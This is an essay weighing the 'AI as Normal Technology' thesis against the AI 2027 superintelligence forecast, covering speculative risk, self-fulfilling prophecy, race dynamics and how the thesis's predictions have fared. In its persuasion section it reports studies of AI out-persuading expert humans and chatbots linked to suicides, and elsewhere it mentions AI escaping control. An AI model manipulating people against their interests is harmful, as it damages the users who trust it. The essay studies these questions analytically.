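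Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it is unclear how to measure the harm of breaking this principle. This moral premise puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions. Alexander and his colleagues ask whether rules to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would pass the same test. This is a good question, because people dispute the factual basis of many laws.

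The pair give a better answer in their May 2026 reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they treat "extraordinary" intervention as a matter of degree. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it must be. A ban on releasing open models would do badly by this standard, but a law against discriminatory hiring software would do fairly well, because researchers can measure the harm and the employer using the software is responsible for it.

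### Would drastic measures do so much damage?

In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against the cell of the table that favours nonproliferation. Nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it was enforceable partly because the weapons need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay access by a few months at most, unless governments also controlled open models and ordinary paid access. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could then defeat the whole policy at once, leaving a society that had not invested in other defences.

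A few months may matter little in the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe but a great deal in Alexander's, where AI companies could reach extreme capabilities comparatively soon. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor think testing before release could give defenders useful time to prepare. They also regard American controls on chip exports as a modest intervention, so they do not oppose every restriction.

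Their best precedent for the damage is encryption, software that scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The US government feared that it would help criminals, so it controlled exports, proposed that all such software include a way in for the government, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case shows how much harm a precautionary policy can do when the technology is useful and the danger limited. But Alexander has in mind a danger that might kill everyone, and the case doesn't show what governments should do about that.

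Alexander and his colleagues also dispute the damage. They say most proposals to regulate AI for safety have made exceptions for open-source projects, and they expect corporate AI to become dangerous long before open models do. Real proposals mainly regulate companies or set up treaties between countries. In their view, this would reduce concentration of power and the risk of misalignment, and so do some good in both worlds. They also doubt that spreading a technology widely makes it easier to respond to surprises. They note that after an attack, a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more quickly if money moved through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

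"Drastic measures" is too broad a label for either side to win the argument in general, so the disagreement is about particular policies. Licences that only the largest companies could afford would do the damage that Narayanan and Kapoor fear, but requiring those companies to report incidents, which both sides support, would not.

### Can policymakers set aside speculative risks?

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor give catastrophic misalignment less weight is that they consider it speculative, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and research could find out whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. This risk was speculative because the number reflected imprecise measurements. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further observations settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war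 in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because it mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, and more observation is unlikely to settle it.

Alexander and his colleagues argue that the distinction is incoherent. Somebody who knew the whole future would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. Ordinary forecasters also disagree about it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this part of the objection. It describes known probabilities as a useful simplification and says that people make almost all decisions under uncertainty, which means the two kinds of risk differ in degree.

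The difference in degree can still be useful. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, considers dangers that seem at first to have about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thinks that if people understood such a danger much better, there would be a 90% chance that they would worry less about it. People usually stop worrying about the dangers they can analyse, so the ones that still worry them are mostly poorly understood. This gives some reason to suspect that AI catastrophe seems frightening partly because it is poorly understood.

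However, it gives no reason to treat the risk as zero in the meantime. Suppose there is a 90% chance that research will show a danger to be unreal and a 10% chance that it will show the danger to be certain. Until the research is done, the right estimate of the risk is 10%. People can expect to be reassured later and still have good reason to prepare now.

Alexander's best example is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread of the virus and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought that very bad scenarios rarely happen and that the world is hard to model. Alexander and his colleagues say that not preparing for a danger because it is too speculative amounts to acting as if one were certain of being safe. They acknowledge that they chose a case in which the alarm was justified, and mention the 1910 scare over Halley's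 Comet as one in which it was not.

The asteroid and virus examples suggest that it is reasonable to wait for better evidence when it will arrive before the harm. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and could expect better measurements soon. In March 2020, anyone who waited to be certain about the virus would have been certain only after it had spread. Uncertainty about a risk is therefore a good reason to fund research, but whether people should also prepare depends on whether the evidence or the harm will come first. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to reduce uncertainty fits the asteroid well. For AI, the two camps disagree partly about which will come first.

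*Dark Speculation* (2025) takes the doubt about probabilities further, arguing that nobody can list all the harms advanced AI might do, so there is no complete set of events to assign probabilities to. It proposes constructing bad outcomes systematically and examining them. Narayanan and Kapoor share the doubt, but they think detailed scenario forecasts make sense only to people with the superintelligence worldview. But they could use scenarios without believing them, since a story about an attack on a hospital's computers may reveal a weakness even if the attack is unlikely.

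Alexander and his colleagues probably overstate how far Narayanan and Kapoor want to ignore speculative risks. They concede that "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't explicitly recommend ignoring them. The essay also proposes resilience as the main approach to every kind of catastrophic risk.

### Preparing for distant risks

Narayanan and Kapoor say that once their world of advanced AI has arrived, people will be better able to prepare for whatever follows it. They give no dates, but Alexander and his colleagues guess from the comparison with the Industrial Revolution that the two have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind. Even with a gap that long, Alexander's group argues, some preparation now would be worthwhile. People today wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less, and prescribed fewer antibiotics. Distant risks are harder to foresee and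 prevent, so they deserve less weight than near ones, but they still deserve some.

The general point is correct. The examples are less helpful because in each one people understood early on roughly how the problem worked. Doctors knew long before resistance was common that bacteria could become resistant. Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about a stage of technology that they think nobody can yet describe, and early action against its dangers may be aimed at the wrong thing.

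The two sides recommend many of the same early steps. Alexander and his colleagues list transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and international cooperation, and call Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". People who disagree completely about the prediction can therefore agree on much of the prescription. The two sides disagree about precautions against superintelligence that would hold back the economy or increase some other risk.

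### The everyday word

The word "normal" already mixed description with approval before anyone applied it to AI. *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), by the psychologist Adam Bear and the philosopher Joshua Knobe, reports four studies of this mixture. In the first, participants answered questions about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave the normal amount.

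The third group's answers tended to fall between the average and the ideal, whereas they should have matched the first group's if "normal" simply meant "usual". Participants put the average amount of television at about four hours a day, the normal amount at about three, and the ideal lower still. In the last study, Bear and Knobe taught people what was common and what was good in an unfamiliar category, and people combined the two when they judged what was normal.

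These experiments did not concern technology, but they suggest why it takes effort to follow Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of "normal" instead of the everyday meaning, though a careful reader can do so. Someone who hears that AI is normal may conclude that it is acceptable as well as unexceptional, and someone who thinks AI is harmful may deny that it is normal even if its adoption has been ordinary.

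### Why join the three?

The superintelligence worldview also combines a forecast with advice. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement, and they conclude that failing to prepare would betray the next generation. That conclusion depends on a duty to future people as well as on the forecast. The combination is easier to notice because they forecast a danger and recommend avoiding it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly recommend the future they predict, so a sentence about that future can be read as a prediction or a recommendation.

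A reader of "AI as Normal Technology" asked in an online discussion why the essay used one adjective for description, prediction and prescription. The reader thought this would cause confusion, and that predictions should be free to change with new information. Narayanan came close to an answer when he told O'Reilly in 2025 that the phrase is "not just a prediction about the future", because people "have the agency to shape it as normal technology". In his view, people and institutions can decide how AI spreads instead of leaving this to the logic of the technology. The guide likewise points to human choices when it calls the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction".

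Nobody can predict what AI will do to society without assuming something about what people will do with AI, so their forecast has to mention choices. But they could have stated the forecast separately from the advice, by writing that AI's effects will be gradual and manageable if people keep control of it through ordinary institutions, and that people should do so. That version is longer and less memorable, but it makes clear that the forecast depends on a condition, so readers can ask how likely people are to meet it.

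## Is the claim self-fulfilling?

A forecast about society can change the outcome, because people hear it and act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will keep control of AI, and they also urge people to do so. Their forecast might therefore come true partly because people believed it.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, explained the idea with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but after a rumour that it cannot pay its debts, some depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so the bank fails. The rumour was false when it began and became true because enough people believed it.

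Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Predictions about Halley's comet can't do this, because they don't affect its orbit. Merton adds that the mistake is hard to spot afterwards, because someone whose rumour caused a bank to fail can point to the failure as proof of having been right from the start.

In a footnote, he names the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy". People now usually call it self-defeating, because the prediction changes behaviour so that it doesn't come true. Jessica Dai gives a possible example in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with the AI researcher Saffron Huang. Forecasts of the 2016 American presidential election strongly favoured Hillary Clinton, and some people think this persuaded her supporters that they didn't need to vote. Dai admits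 that this explanation came after the event and that nobody is likely to volunteer that this is why they stayed at home.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets a stricter test. The belief must cause the behaviour that makes it true, and a different belief would have led to a different outcome. At least some of the people involved must also mistakenly think their belief simply reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to do the same, but they know this is why, so Biggs doesn't count their expectation as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

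Biggs also drops Merton's condition that the belief must be false at the start, because sometimes there is no clear fact that would make the belief true or false. Suppose the police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back. It may make little sense to ask whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand, but one can still ask whether it would have gone home if the police had shown restraint.

### Applying the idea to AI

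Suppose governments, companies and the public believe that ordinary institutions can govern AI. They pay for inspectors, write liability rules and train people to supervise AI systems. AI then stays under control partly because of those measures, and they conclude that it was governable all along. If they had thought control was hopeless, they might not have taken those measures, and AI might have proved as hard to control as they feared.

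The normal technology thesis raises this possibility because much of the control it describes depends on institutions that people have yet to build or strengthen. To that extent, AI resembles Biggs's crowd. Nobody can fully say yet whether AI is governable, because that depends partly on what people do next.

Watters makes a related complaint, that calling AI "normal" encourages people to surrender and accept it. The question here is instead whether calling it normal will lead people to govern it better.

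Researchers can sometimes test whether a belief fulfils itself. In one kind of experiment Biggs describes, they pick pupils at random, convince the teacher that these pupils have unusual potential, and at the end of the year compare their results with their classmates'. Nobody can run such a test on a society's belief about AI, because there is no second society that holds the opposite belief.

### A prediction with a condition

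Narayanan and Kapoor say that the outcome depends on what people do. For this reason, they call the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and they accept that human choices could even lead to the future described in *AI 2027*.

If some choices could lead to *AI 2027*, the thesis has to be a conditional prediction. It has to mean that people will keep control of AI if they make enough of the right kind of effort, not that AI will stay normal whatever they do. A doctor makes a similar prediction by telling a patient, "You will recover if you take these tablets." If the patient throws the tablets away and gets worse, that doesn't show that the doctor was wrong. But to tell the patient's family whether the patient will recover, the doctor also has to judge how likely the patient is to take the tablets.

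Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast the median outcome, so they must estimate how much effort people will make. Their May 2026 reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best guide to that estimate. They write that policymakers can either invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions". They add that better defences are "not automatic" and require money and planning.

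Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about whether the United States will build resilience. Doing so requires legislators to pass laws and provide funds, agencies to work together, and someone to get warnings quickly to the people who need them. They say that procedures and opportunities to block decisions have accumulated over decades and made it hard for the federal government to act, and that its record on resilience is "underwhelming". When they wrote, they had not seen concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

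This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less secure than the title suggests. Even if ordinary institutions can control AI, their own evidence gives reason to doubt that governments will build those institutions in time. The reply also suggests how their advice could fail without a superintelligence. If governments neglect resilience and a serious attack follows, they may turn to emergency powers and bans on open models, treating a normal technology as abnormal.

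### Two invented worlds

An example with invented numbers shows when belief in the thesis would help. In one world, a serious institutional effort raises the chance that people keep control of AI from 60% to 95%. If the probability that people make this effort is e, the overall chance of keeping control is 0.60 + 0.35e. In another world, the chance is 60% whatever anyone does.

Suppose the probability of a serious effort is 40% if nobody has heard of the normal technology thesis. Belief in the thesis might raise this to 80% if people conclude that their work will succeed, or lower it to 10% if they conclude that there is little to worry about.

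| Effect of the belief | Probability of a serious effort | Chance of control where effort matters | Chance of control where effort makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody has heard of the thesis | 40% | 74% | 60% |
| People try harder | 80% | 88% | 60% |
| People become complacent | 10% | 63.5% | 60% |

Believing the forecast makes it more likely to come true only if the belief leads people to put in more effort and that effort makes a difference. If effort makes no difference, a forecast about AI can't affect the result any more than a forecast about the comet can. If effort does make a difference but the belief makes people complacent, the chance of control falls from 74% to 63.5%, and the forecast is self-defeating.

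In a more extreme case, everybody makes the effort if experts announce a 95% chance of control, and nobody does if they announce 60%. If that effort raises the chance from 60% to 95%, either announcement would be accurate once made, so the experts could not choose between them by studying AI alone. If people instead relaxed on hearing 95% and worked hard on hearing 60%, either announcement would be wrong.

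The example treats all effort as the same, which leaves out much of the dispute with the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander and his colleagues expect ordinary methods of control to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Belief in the normal technology thesis might lead a government to spend more on hospital computer security and less on alignment research. If Alexander's group is right, total effort could rise while the chance of keeping control of AI fell.

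### Effort or complacency?

People are more likely to work on a problem if they think the work is necessary and has a good chance of success. Narayanan and Kapoor give readers reason to expect success, but they may also make the work seem less necessary. Their remark in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard" could have either effect on a busy official.

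Some writers fear complacency. oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people, oliviahelens included, want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. Dialogue Review's *Beware the magical mundane*, which is about AI in general, warns that the technology is becoming "reassuringly boring" and that people may stop noticing the challenges ahead. Neither offers evidence that belief in the thesis has reduced anyone's efforts.

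In Jotwell, Paul Ohm reads "AI as Normal Technology" as saying that laws against the catastrophic risks of artificial general intelligence would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. His example of legislation that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too aggressive is the frontier AI safety bill that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Ohm adds that their argument does not extend to laws about the harms of present systems, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. On his reading, the thesis encourages effort against some risks and discourages it against others, so its overall effect depends on which risks turn out to matter.

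People can treat AI as normal and still prepare for unlikely disasters. Quartz points out that regulators test banks against financial crises that may never come, and that cities have building codes for earthquakes that may not strike for decades. These are ordinary precautions, but people have to pay for them when nothing is going wrong.

Software security gives some evidence that effort matters. For years, free programs have searched code for flaws on a scale no human could match, and attackers could use them as easily as anyone else. In their reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say these programs became core tools of defence. The cyberdefence industry largely paid for them, and defenders had better access to their own systems. The same programs might have done much more harm if nobody had spent that money.

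Merton's bank example suggests how to protect such efforts from changes in public mood. According to Merton, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. After Congress set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, the average over the next twelve years was 28 a year. Many weak banks had already closed by then, so insurance doesn't explain the whole drop. But insured depositors had much less reason to rush to withdraw their money, whatever they had heard about their bank.

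Merton concludes that fears fulfil themselves only where people have not set up deliberate institutional controls. With such controls, keeping AI under control would depend less on what people believe about it. For example, a legal duty to report serious AI incidents would still apply after the public had lost interest.

### Talk of a race

People have also called the superintelligence worldview self-fulfilling. In *AI 2027*, the US government begins to think AI could give it a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare and draws AI companies closer to it. China steals the leading American model, and an arms race follows, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. If officials believe this story, they may start the race it describes. Merton gave much the same example in 1948, in which two nations that think war is inevitable arm in response to each other's defensive moves and so help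 bring about the war.

Huang and Dai each make part of this charge in their conversation for Reboot. Huang, who works on AI's effects on society at Anthropic, objects that *AI 2027* makes its future look inevitable and doesn't show readers where they could change it. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found it depressing. Dai says a country that assumes a rival wants to escalate can see every move by the rival as confirmation and respond in ways that cause real escalation, as she thinks happened early in the Cold War.

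Quartz argues that extreme stories about AI are useful because they justify extreme responses, and that a race with China gives AI companies an excuse to skip safety testing.

*AI 2027* denies that its forecast is meant to be self-fulfilling. A commenter on *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes its footnote about people who mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of fulfilling a prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this", the footnote says, giving as the reason a hope that the scenario won't happen. *AI 2027* would prefer people to treat the scenario as a warning and prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, would be glad if belief in their forecast helped to bring it about.

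Huang reports that Kokotajlo did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that his group would have much influence. The group would publish policy recommendations later, and he thought they would make more sense to people who already understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to leaving the matter to a few powerful people. Huang thinks he underrates his influence and asks why the group didn't wait and publish the recommendations with the scenario.

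Both views are partly right. Companies already competed for customers, and the United States and China were already rivals, so one scenario probably added little to the pressure to race. But belief in a decisive prize raises the perceived stakes above those of ordinary competition. If coming second looks as bad as a catastrophic accident, skipping a safety test can seem reasonable. Even a government that doubts the prize is real may race because it thinks its rival believes in it, much as a sensible depositor joins a run on a sound bank because others are withdrawing their money.

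Talk of an AI race can start one more easily than it can produce a superintelligence. Belief in a forecast can attract money and speed up research, and Huang notes that investors sometimes make a fashionable product win by paying for it. But money can't make a fundamentally flawed design work. Calling the forecast self-fulfilling also doesn't show that it is false. If a decisive advantage is within reach, governments will have a reason to race whether or not anyone writes about it, and an early warning might help them agree on limits.

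### When self-fulfilment is a fault

Self-fulfilment is a defect in a forecast when the forecaster overlooks or conceals it. If a forecaster says that people have a 95% chance of keeping control of AI but doesn't mention that this assumes a large and expensive effort, readers get a false idea of the risk and may cut the spending that the forecast depends on. Forecasters are also wrong to treat success as proof that AI was never hard to control. If institutions kept AI under control, that is a reason to keep those institutions.

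A recommendation is meant to change what happens. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, notes that sociologists had come to see beliefs as possible causes of events and as means of reaching long-range aims. An engineer might tell a town that building a flood barrier will keep it dry. If the town builds one and stays dry, nobody complains that the advice influenced the result. The engineer would deserve blame for recommending the wrong barrier, or for exaggerating how likely it was to work in order to win the vote.

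When Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI will stay under control only if people act to keep it that way, they avoid the mistake of predicting an outcome without mentioning the actions it depends on. But someone who knows only the slogan "AI is a normal technology" could easily take it as a promise that AI will stay under control by itself.

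## Can the claim be tested, and how has it fared?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make several predictions meant to show whether AI "is behaving like normal technology", and events have begun to test some of them. But they also expect the camps to be left with differences that are "unlikely to be empirically resolved", and the core of their thesis is so general that few events could refute it.

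Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the thesis strikes many readers as almost tautological. A tautology, such as "it will rain tomorrow or it won't", is true whatever happens, so it predicts nothing. They explain that a worldview can seem tautological to the people who hold it even when another group finds the opposite view just as obvious. That answers the literal charge, because two contradictory views can't both be tautologies, but it doesn't tell readers which events would show that the thesis is false.

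### The framework and the predictions

According to the guide, the core of the thesis is its "underlying causal framework", not any particular effect of AI. Anyone who agrees that AI affects society through products, adoption and institutions, and that people can intervene along the way, already accepts the thesis.

This framework fits very different outcomes. If hospitals adopt AI slowly, its supporters can point to safety rules, and if programmers adopt it quickly, they can point to the lack of such rules. Both explanations may be correct, but a framework that fits either outcome doesn't predict which one will happen. The framework would be wrong if an AI system went from a laboratory to running much of the economy without anyone choosing to deploy it, but such an event would be obvious without a test.

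The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued that researchers can reasonably keep their central ideas when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos thought a research programme deserved confidence while it kept predicting new facts, but not if it only explained facts after the event. By that standard, Narayanan and Kapoor may keep their framework after a failed prediction. Their predictions still matter because they are the best evidence of whether the framework is useful.

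These predictions are hard to score because Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome but not how far the actual outcome might be from it. Even if a forecaster's medians are perfect, about half of all results will fall on each side of them, so one surprise proves little.

The guide adds that if the two are wrong, they will more likely be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". This should make the thesis easier to test, since one clear failure would cast doubt on the rest. Yet the guide also says readers can accept the economic arguments without the safety arguments. If the arguments are that separate, the thesis could be half wrong, because AI could spread slowly through the economy and still escape control.

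Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project complain that they could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to "commit to a specific timeline". They wanted a probability that transformative AI will arrive by a given date. Without one, they couldn't tell whether the two thought it might come in as little as 25 years or take as long as 200.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that scenario forecasting belongs to the other worldview, and that they are concrete where they think they can be. This is a good reason not to write a story about 2035 but a weaker reason not to give a probability, because someone who thinks the details of 2035 are unknowable can still estimate the chance that AI will by then do a tenth of today's paid work. They distrust such estimates in general, so their position is at least consistent. But they could praise the 2021 predictions that Kokotajlo, an opponent, made about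 technology, and fault the ones he made about society, only because he had written them down.

### What they have committed themselves to

The essay nevertheless contains several claims that evidence could count against.

| Subject | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" on geopolitical events, particularly teams with simple automated tools | None |
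| Persuasion | The same, for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest" | None |
| Economy | Transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades" | None more exact |
| High-stakes uses | "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks" | None |
| Control | Keeping control "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs" | The foreseeable future |
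| Work | "an increasing percentage of human jobs and tasks will be related to AI control" | None |

Narayanan took a bigger risk of being proved wrong in his conversation with Ajeya Cotra for Asterisk. A commenter in the online discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This commitment can be tested because it includes a date, a visible product and a stated consequence.

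Narayanan's test would be more conclusive if it specified a success rate, because whether the condition has been met depends on how often such an assistant may fail. An assistant that booked the right flight nineteen times out of twenty would impress a reviewer, but it would cost someone who flies every week a ticket about every five months. oliviahelens observes that many people already let AI answer their emails and text messages without their input. But Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any job from 2022 from start to finish.

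Most of the other dates come from the joint article in Asterisk. It says AI systems may match or beat experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It also says it would not be very surprising if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. The article predicts that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that early that year people will still do most jobs and AI will not be able to "independently discover new science". Narayanan and Kapoor, speaking only for themselves, add that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

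Several of these statements are only about what could happen, so no result could prove them wrong. For example, a statement that AI might fail to book flights in 2029 would not be wrong if AI booked them perfectly.

Benchmark scores have risen quickly enough to make the 2027 or 2028 date look reasonable. The joint article mentions ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that the best AI score was below 1% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that high scores reveal little about whether AI can do a job. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also see a gap between tests and real work, but they think it is smaller and treat some tests of AI research skills as important evidence.

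There is already evidence against the statement about new science. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many included computer-checkable proofs, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A defender could ask whether mathematics counts as science and who chose the problems. The word "independently" matters too. When Anthropic said in September that its model Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system, a Copenhagen group told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the mathematics holds up, the joint statement will probably have failed more than two years early. Both camps would be wrong, but this would be more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, since the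 others agreed to the slow forecast "only barely".

The clearest condition for failure is that someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade of the joint article. In that case, the article says, the normal technology view has "failed and/or is no longer useful". The "and/or" allows for the milder conclusion that the framework was right for its time but no longer applies. The article also allows that the framework could survive a more gradual route to strong AGI. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people won't necessarily know whether AGI has been built, even afterwards. The joint article's definition of strong AGI reduces this problem, but people could still argue for years about whether a system does "virtually everything" that people can do.

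### Forecasting elections and wars

Forecasters commonly measure their accuracy with the Brier score. For each event, they take the probability they gave and subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. They square the difference and average the results over many events. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has little room to beat people. Suppose that, on the best available information, an event has probability p, and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's expected score is

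p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Skill can reduce (q − p)² to zero by bringing the forecast, q, to the true probability, p, but it can't reduce p(1 − p), the "irreducible error". If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 80% expects 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained people are already close to p on geopolitical questions. They contrast this with chess, where an enormous amount of calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage.

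oliviahelens writes that events are already falsifying the prediction, and cites 2026 figures from the Forecasting Research Institute. Language models have overtaken the median member of the public but trail superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, by about 20%. If recent progress continues in a straight line, they will draw level by mid-2027.

The prediction still stands on these figures, because AI is behind the best people. Even a tie in 2027 would be consistent with it, since Narayanan and Kapoor deny only that AI will do meaningfully better. Only results after a tie would be informative. AI's scores should then level off near those of the best human teams if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and keep improving if Alexander is right.

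Alexander agrees that forecasting has some irreducible error but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. He argues that people looking for the limit in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits, by 2010 individual superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified, and by 2020 teams of superforecasters. In his account, better methods surpassed each supposed limit. He concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room for improvement may not be large.

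Other evidence on how much room there is for better forecasts is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study of prediction markets, where people bet on events. The markets' typical errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports, and 6% smaller for films. This may mean that the simple models were already near the limit, but the post still favors the opposing scenario, with about 70% confidence. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) warns against declaring things unpredictable too early, because predictability depends on what information a forecaster has.

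Narayanan and Kapoor accept this last point. They say in the guide that irreducible error is not fixed, that better polling or training can lower it, and that advances in AI may improve human forecasters too. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If an AI system beat a human team, someone could answer that the team would catch up once it had the same data and had learned from the AI. oliviahelens calls a related claim, that AI is never more intelligent than people who use AI, approximately true by construction.

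Chess shows that a claim about people working with machines can be tested. According to oliviahelens, the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a human with a computer beat the strongest computer alone. The human had stopped adding anything by about 2013. In the essay's prediction about forecasting, the human team may use "simple automated tools", which presumably excludes a leading language model. A contest on those terms would be fair if both sides agreed beforehand on the tools and on how large a lead counts as "meaningful". Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction needs some care, because they have not decided how much to allow for people's minor weaknesses, such as probabilities that are systematically too high or too low.

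### Persuading people against their own interests

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This evidence doesn't refute the prediction as originally worded, although it appears to. The prediction concerns people who act against their own interests, for example by sending their savings to a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted this kind of evidence more than a year earlier. In an older study, people persuaded by a language model donated a £20 bonus to charity, and they objected that people often donate voluntarily. A donation costs money, but a generous person may not regard it as a loss.

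The reasoning behind the prediction does less well. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not surpass trained people because they thought trained people were already near the limit of what anyone could achieve. But if canvassers had been near the limit of persuading people to give, nothing could have almost tripled their results. A defender of the reasoning would have to explain why people are near the limit for harmful requests but far from it for charitable ones. People may resist more when they have more to lose. AI may also have succeeded through patience, and the essay leaves open how much allowance to make for people's limited patience, but an almost threefold difference is large for what it calls a "minor" limitation.

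oliviahelens relies on two other kinds of evidence. In a controlled study from 2025, the language model GPT-4 won most of its one-to-one debates against people when it had personal information about its opponents. Changing one's mind in a debate costs nothing, so this is further from the prediction than the donations are. oliviahelens also mentions several suicides linked to chatbots. These are much closer to the kind of harm that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, but individual cases can't show how much the chatbot contributed or whether a manipulative person would have had less influence.

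Researchers cannot ethically run the most relevant experiment, in which AI and professional manipulators try to talk people into seriously harming themselves. They could test smaller losses, such as persuading people to choose the worse of two savings accounts, and refund the money afterwards. Until someone does, supporters can correctly say that nobody has tested the prediction, and critics that every closely related test has gone against it.

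### Adoption and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new AI applications "a key metric to track". The share of American firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same US Census Bureau question (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026; Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026).

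A rise of four points in eight months is six points a year, and at that rate half of all firms would use AI in about five years. Electric motors took roughly twenty years to provide half of the mechanical drive in American factories. The two figures measure different things, so they don't establish that AI is spreading faster. The share of mechanical drive shows how much of the work electricity did, while a firm can count as an AI user even if only one employee uses it to draft letters.

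Other measures give mixed results. Alexander suggests looking at what people pay for AI, which has grown very quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and The Business Times reported a figure above $40 billion in August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%. A supporter of the thesis would expect heavy spending and slow reorganisation, though a critic would answer that profits often lag even when a technology is about to transform an industry.

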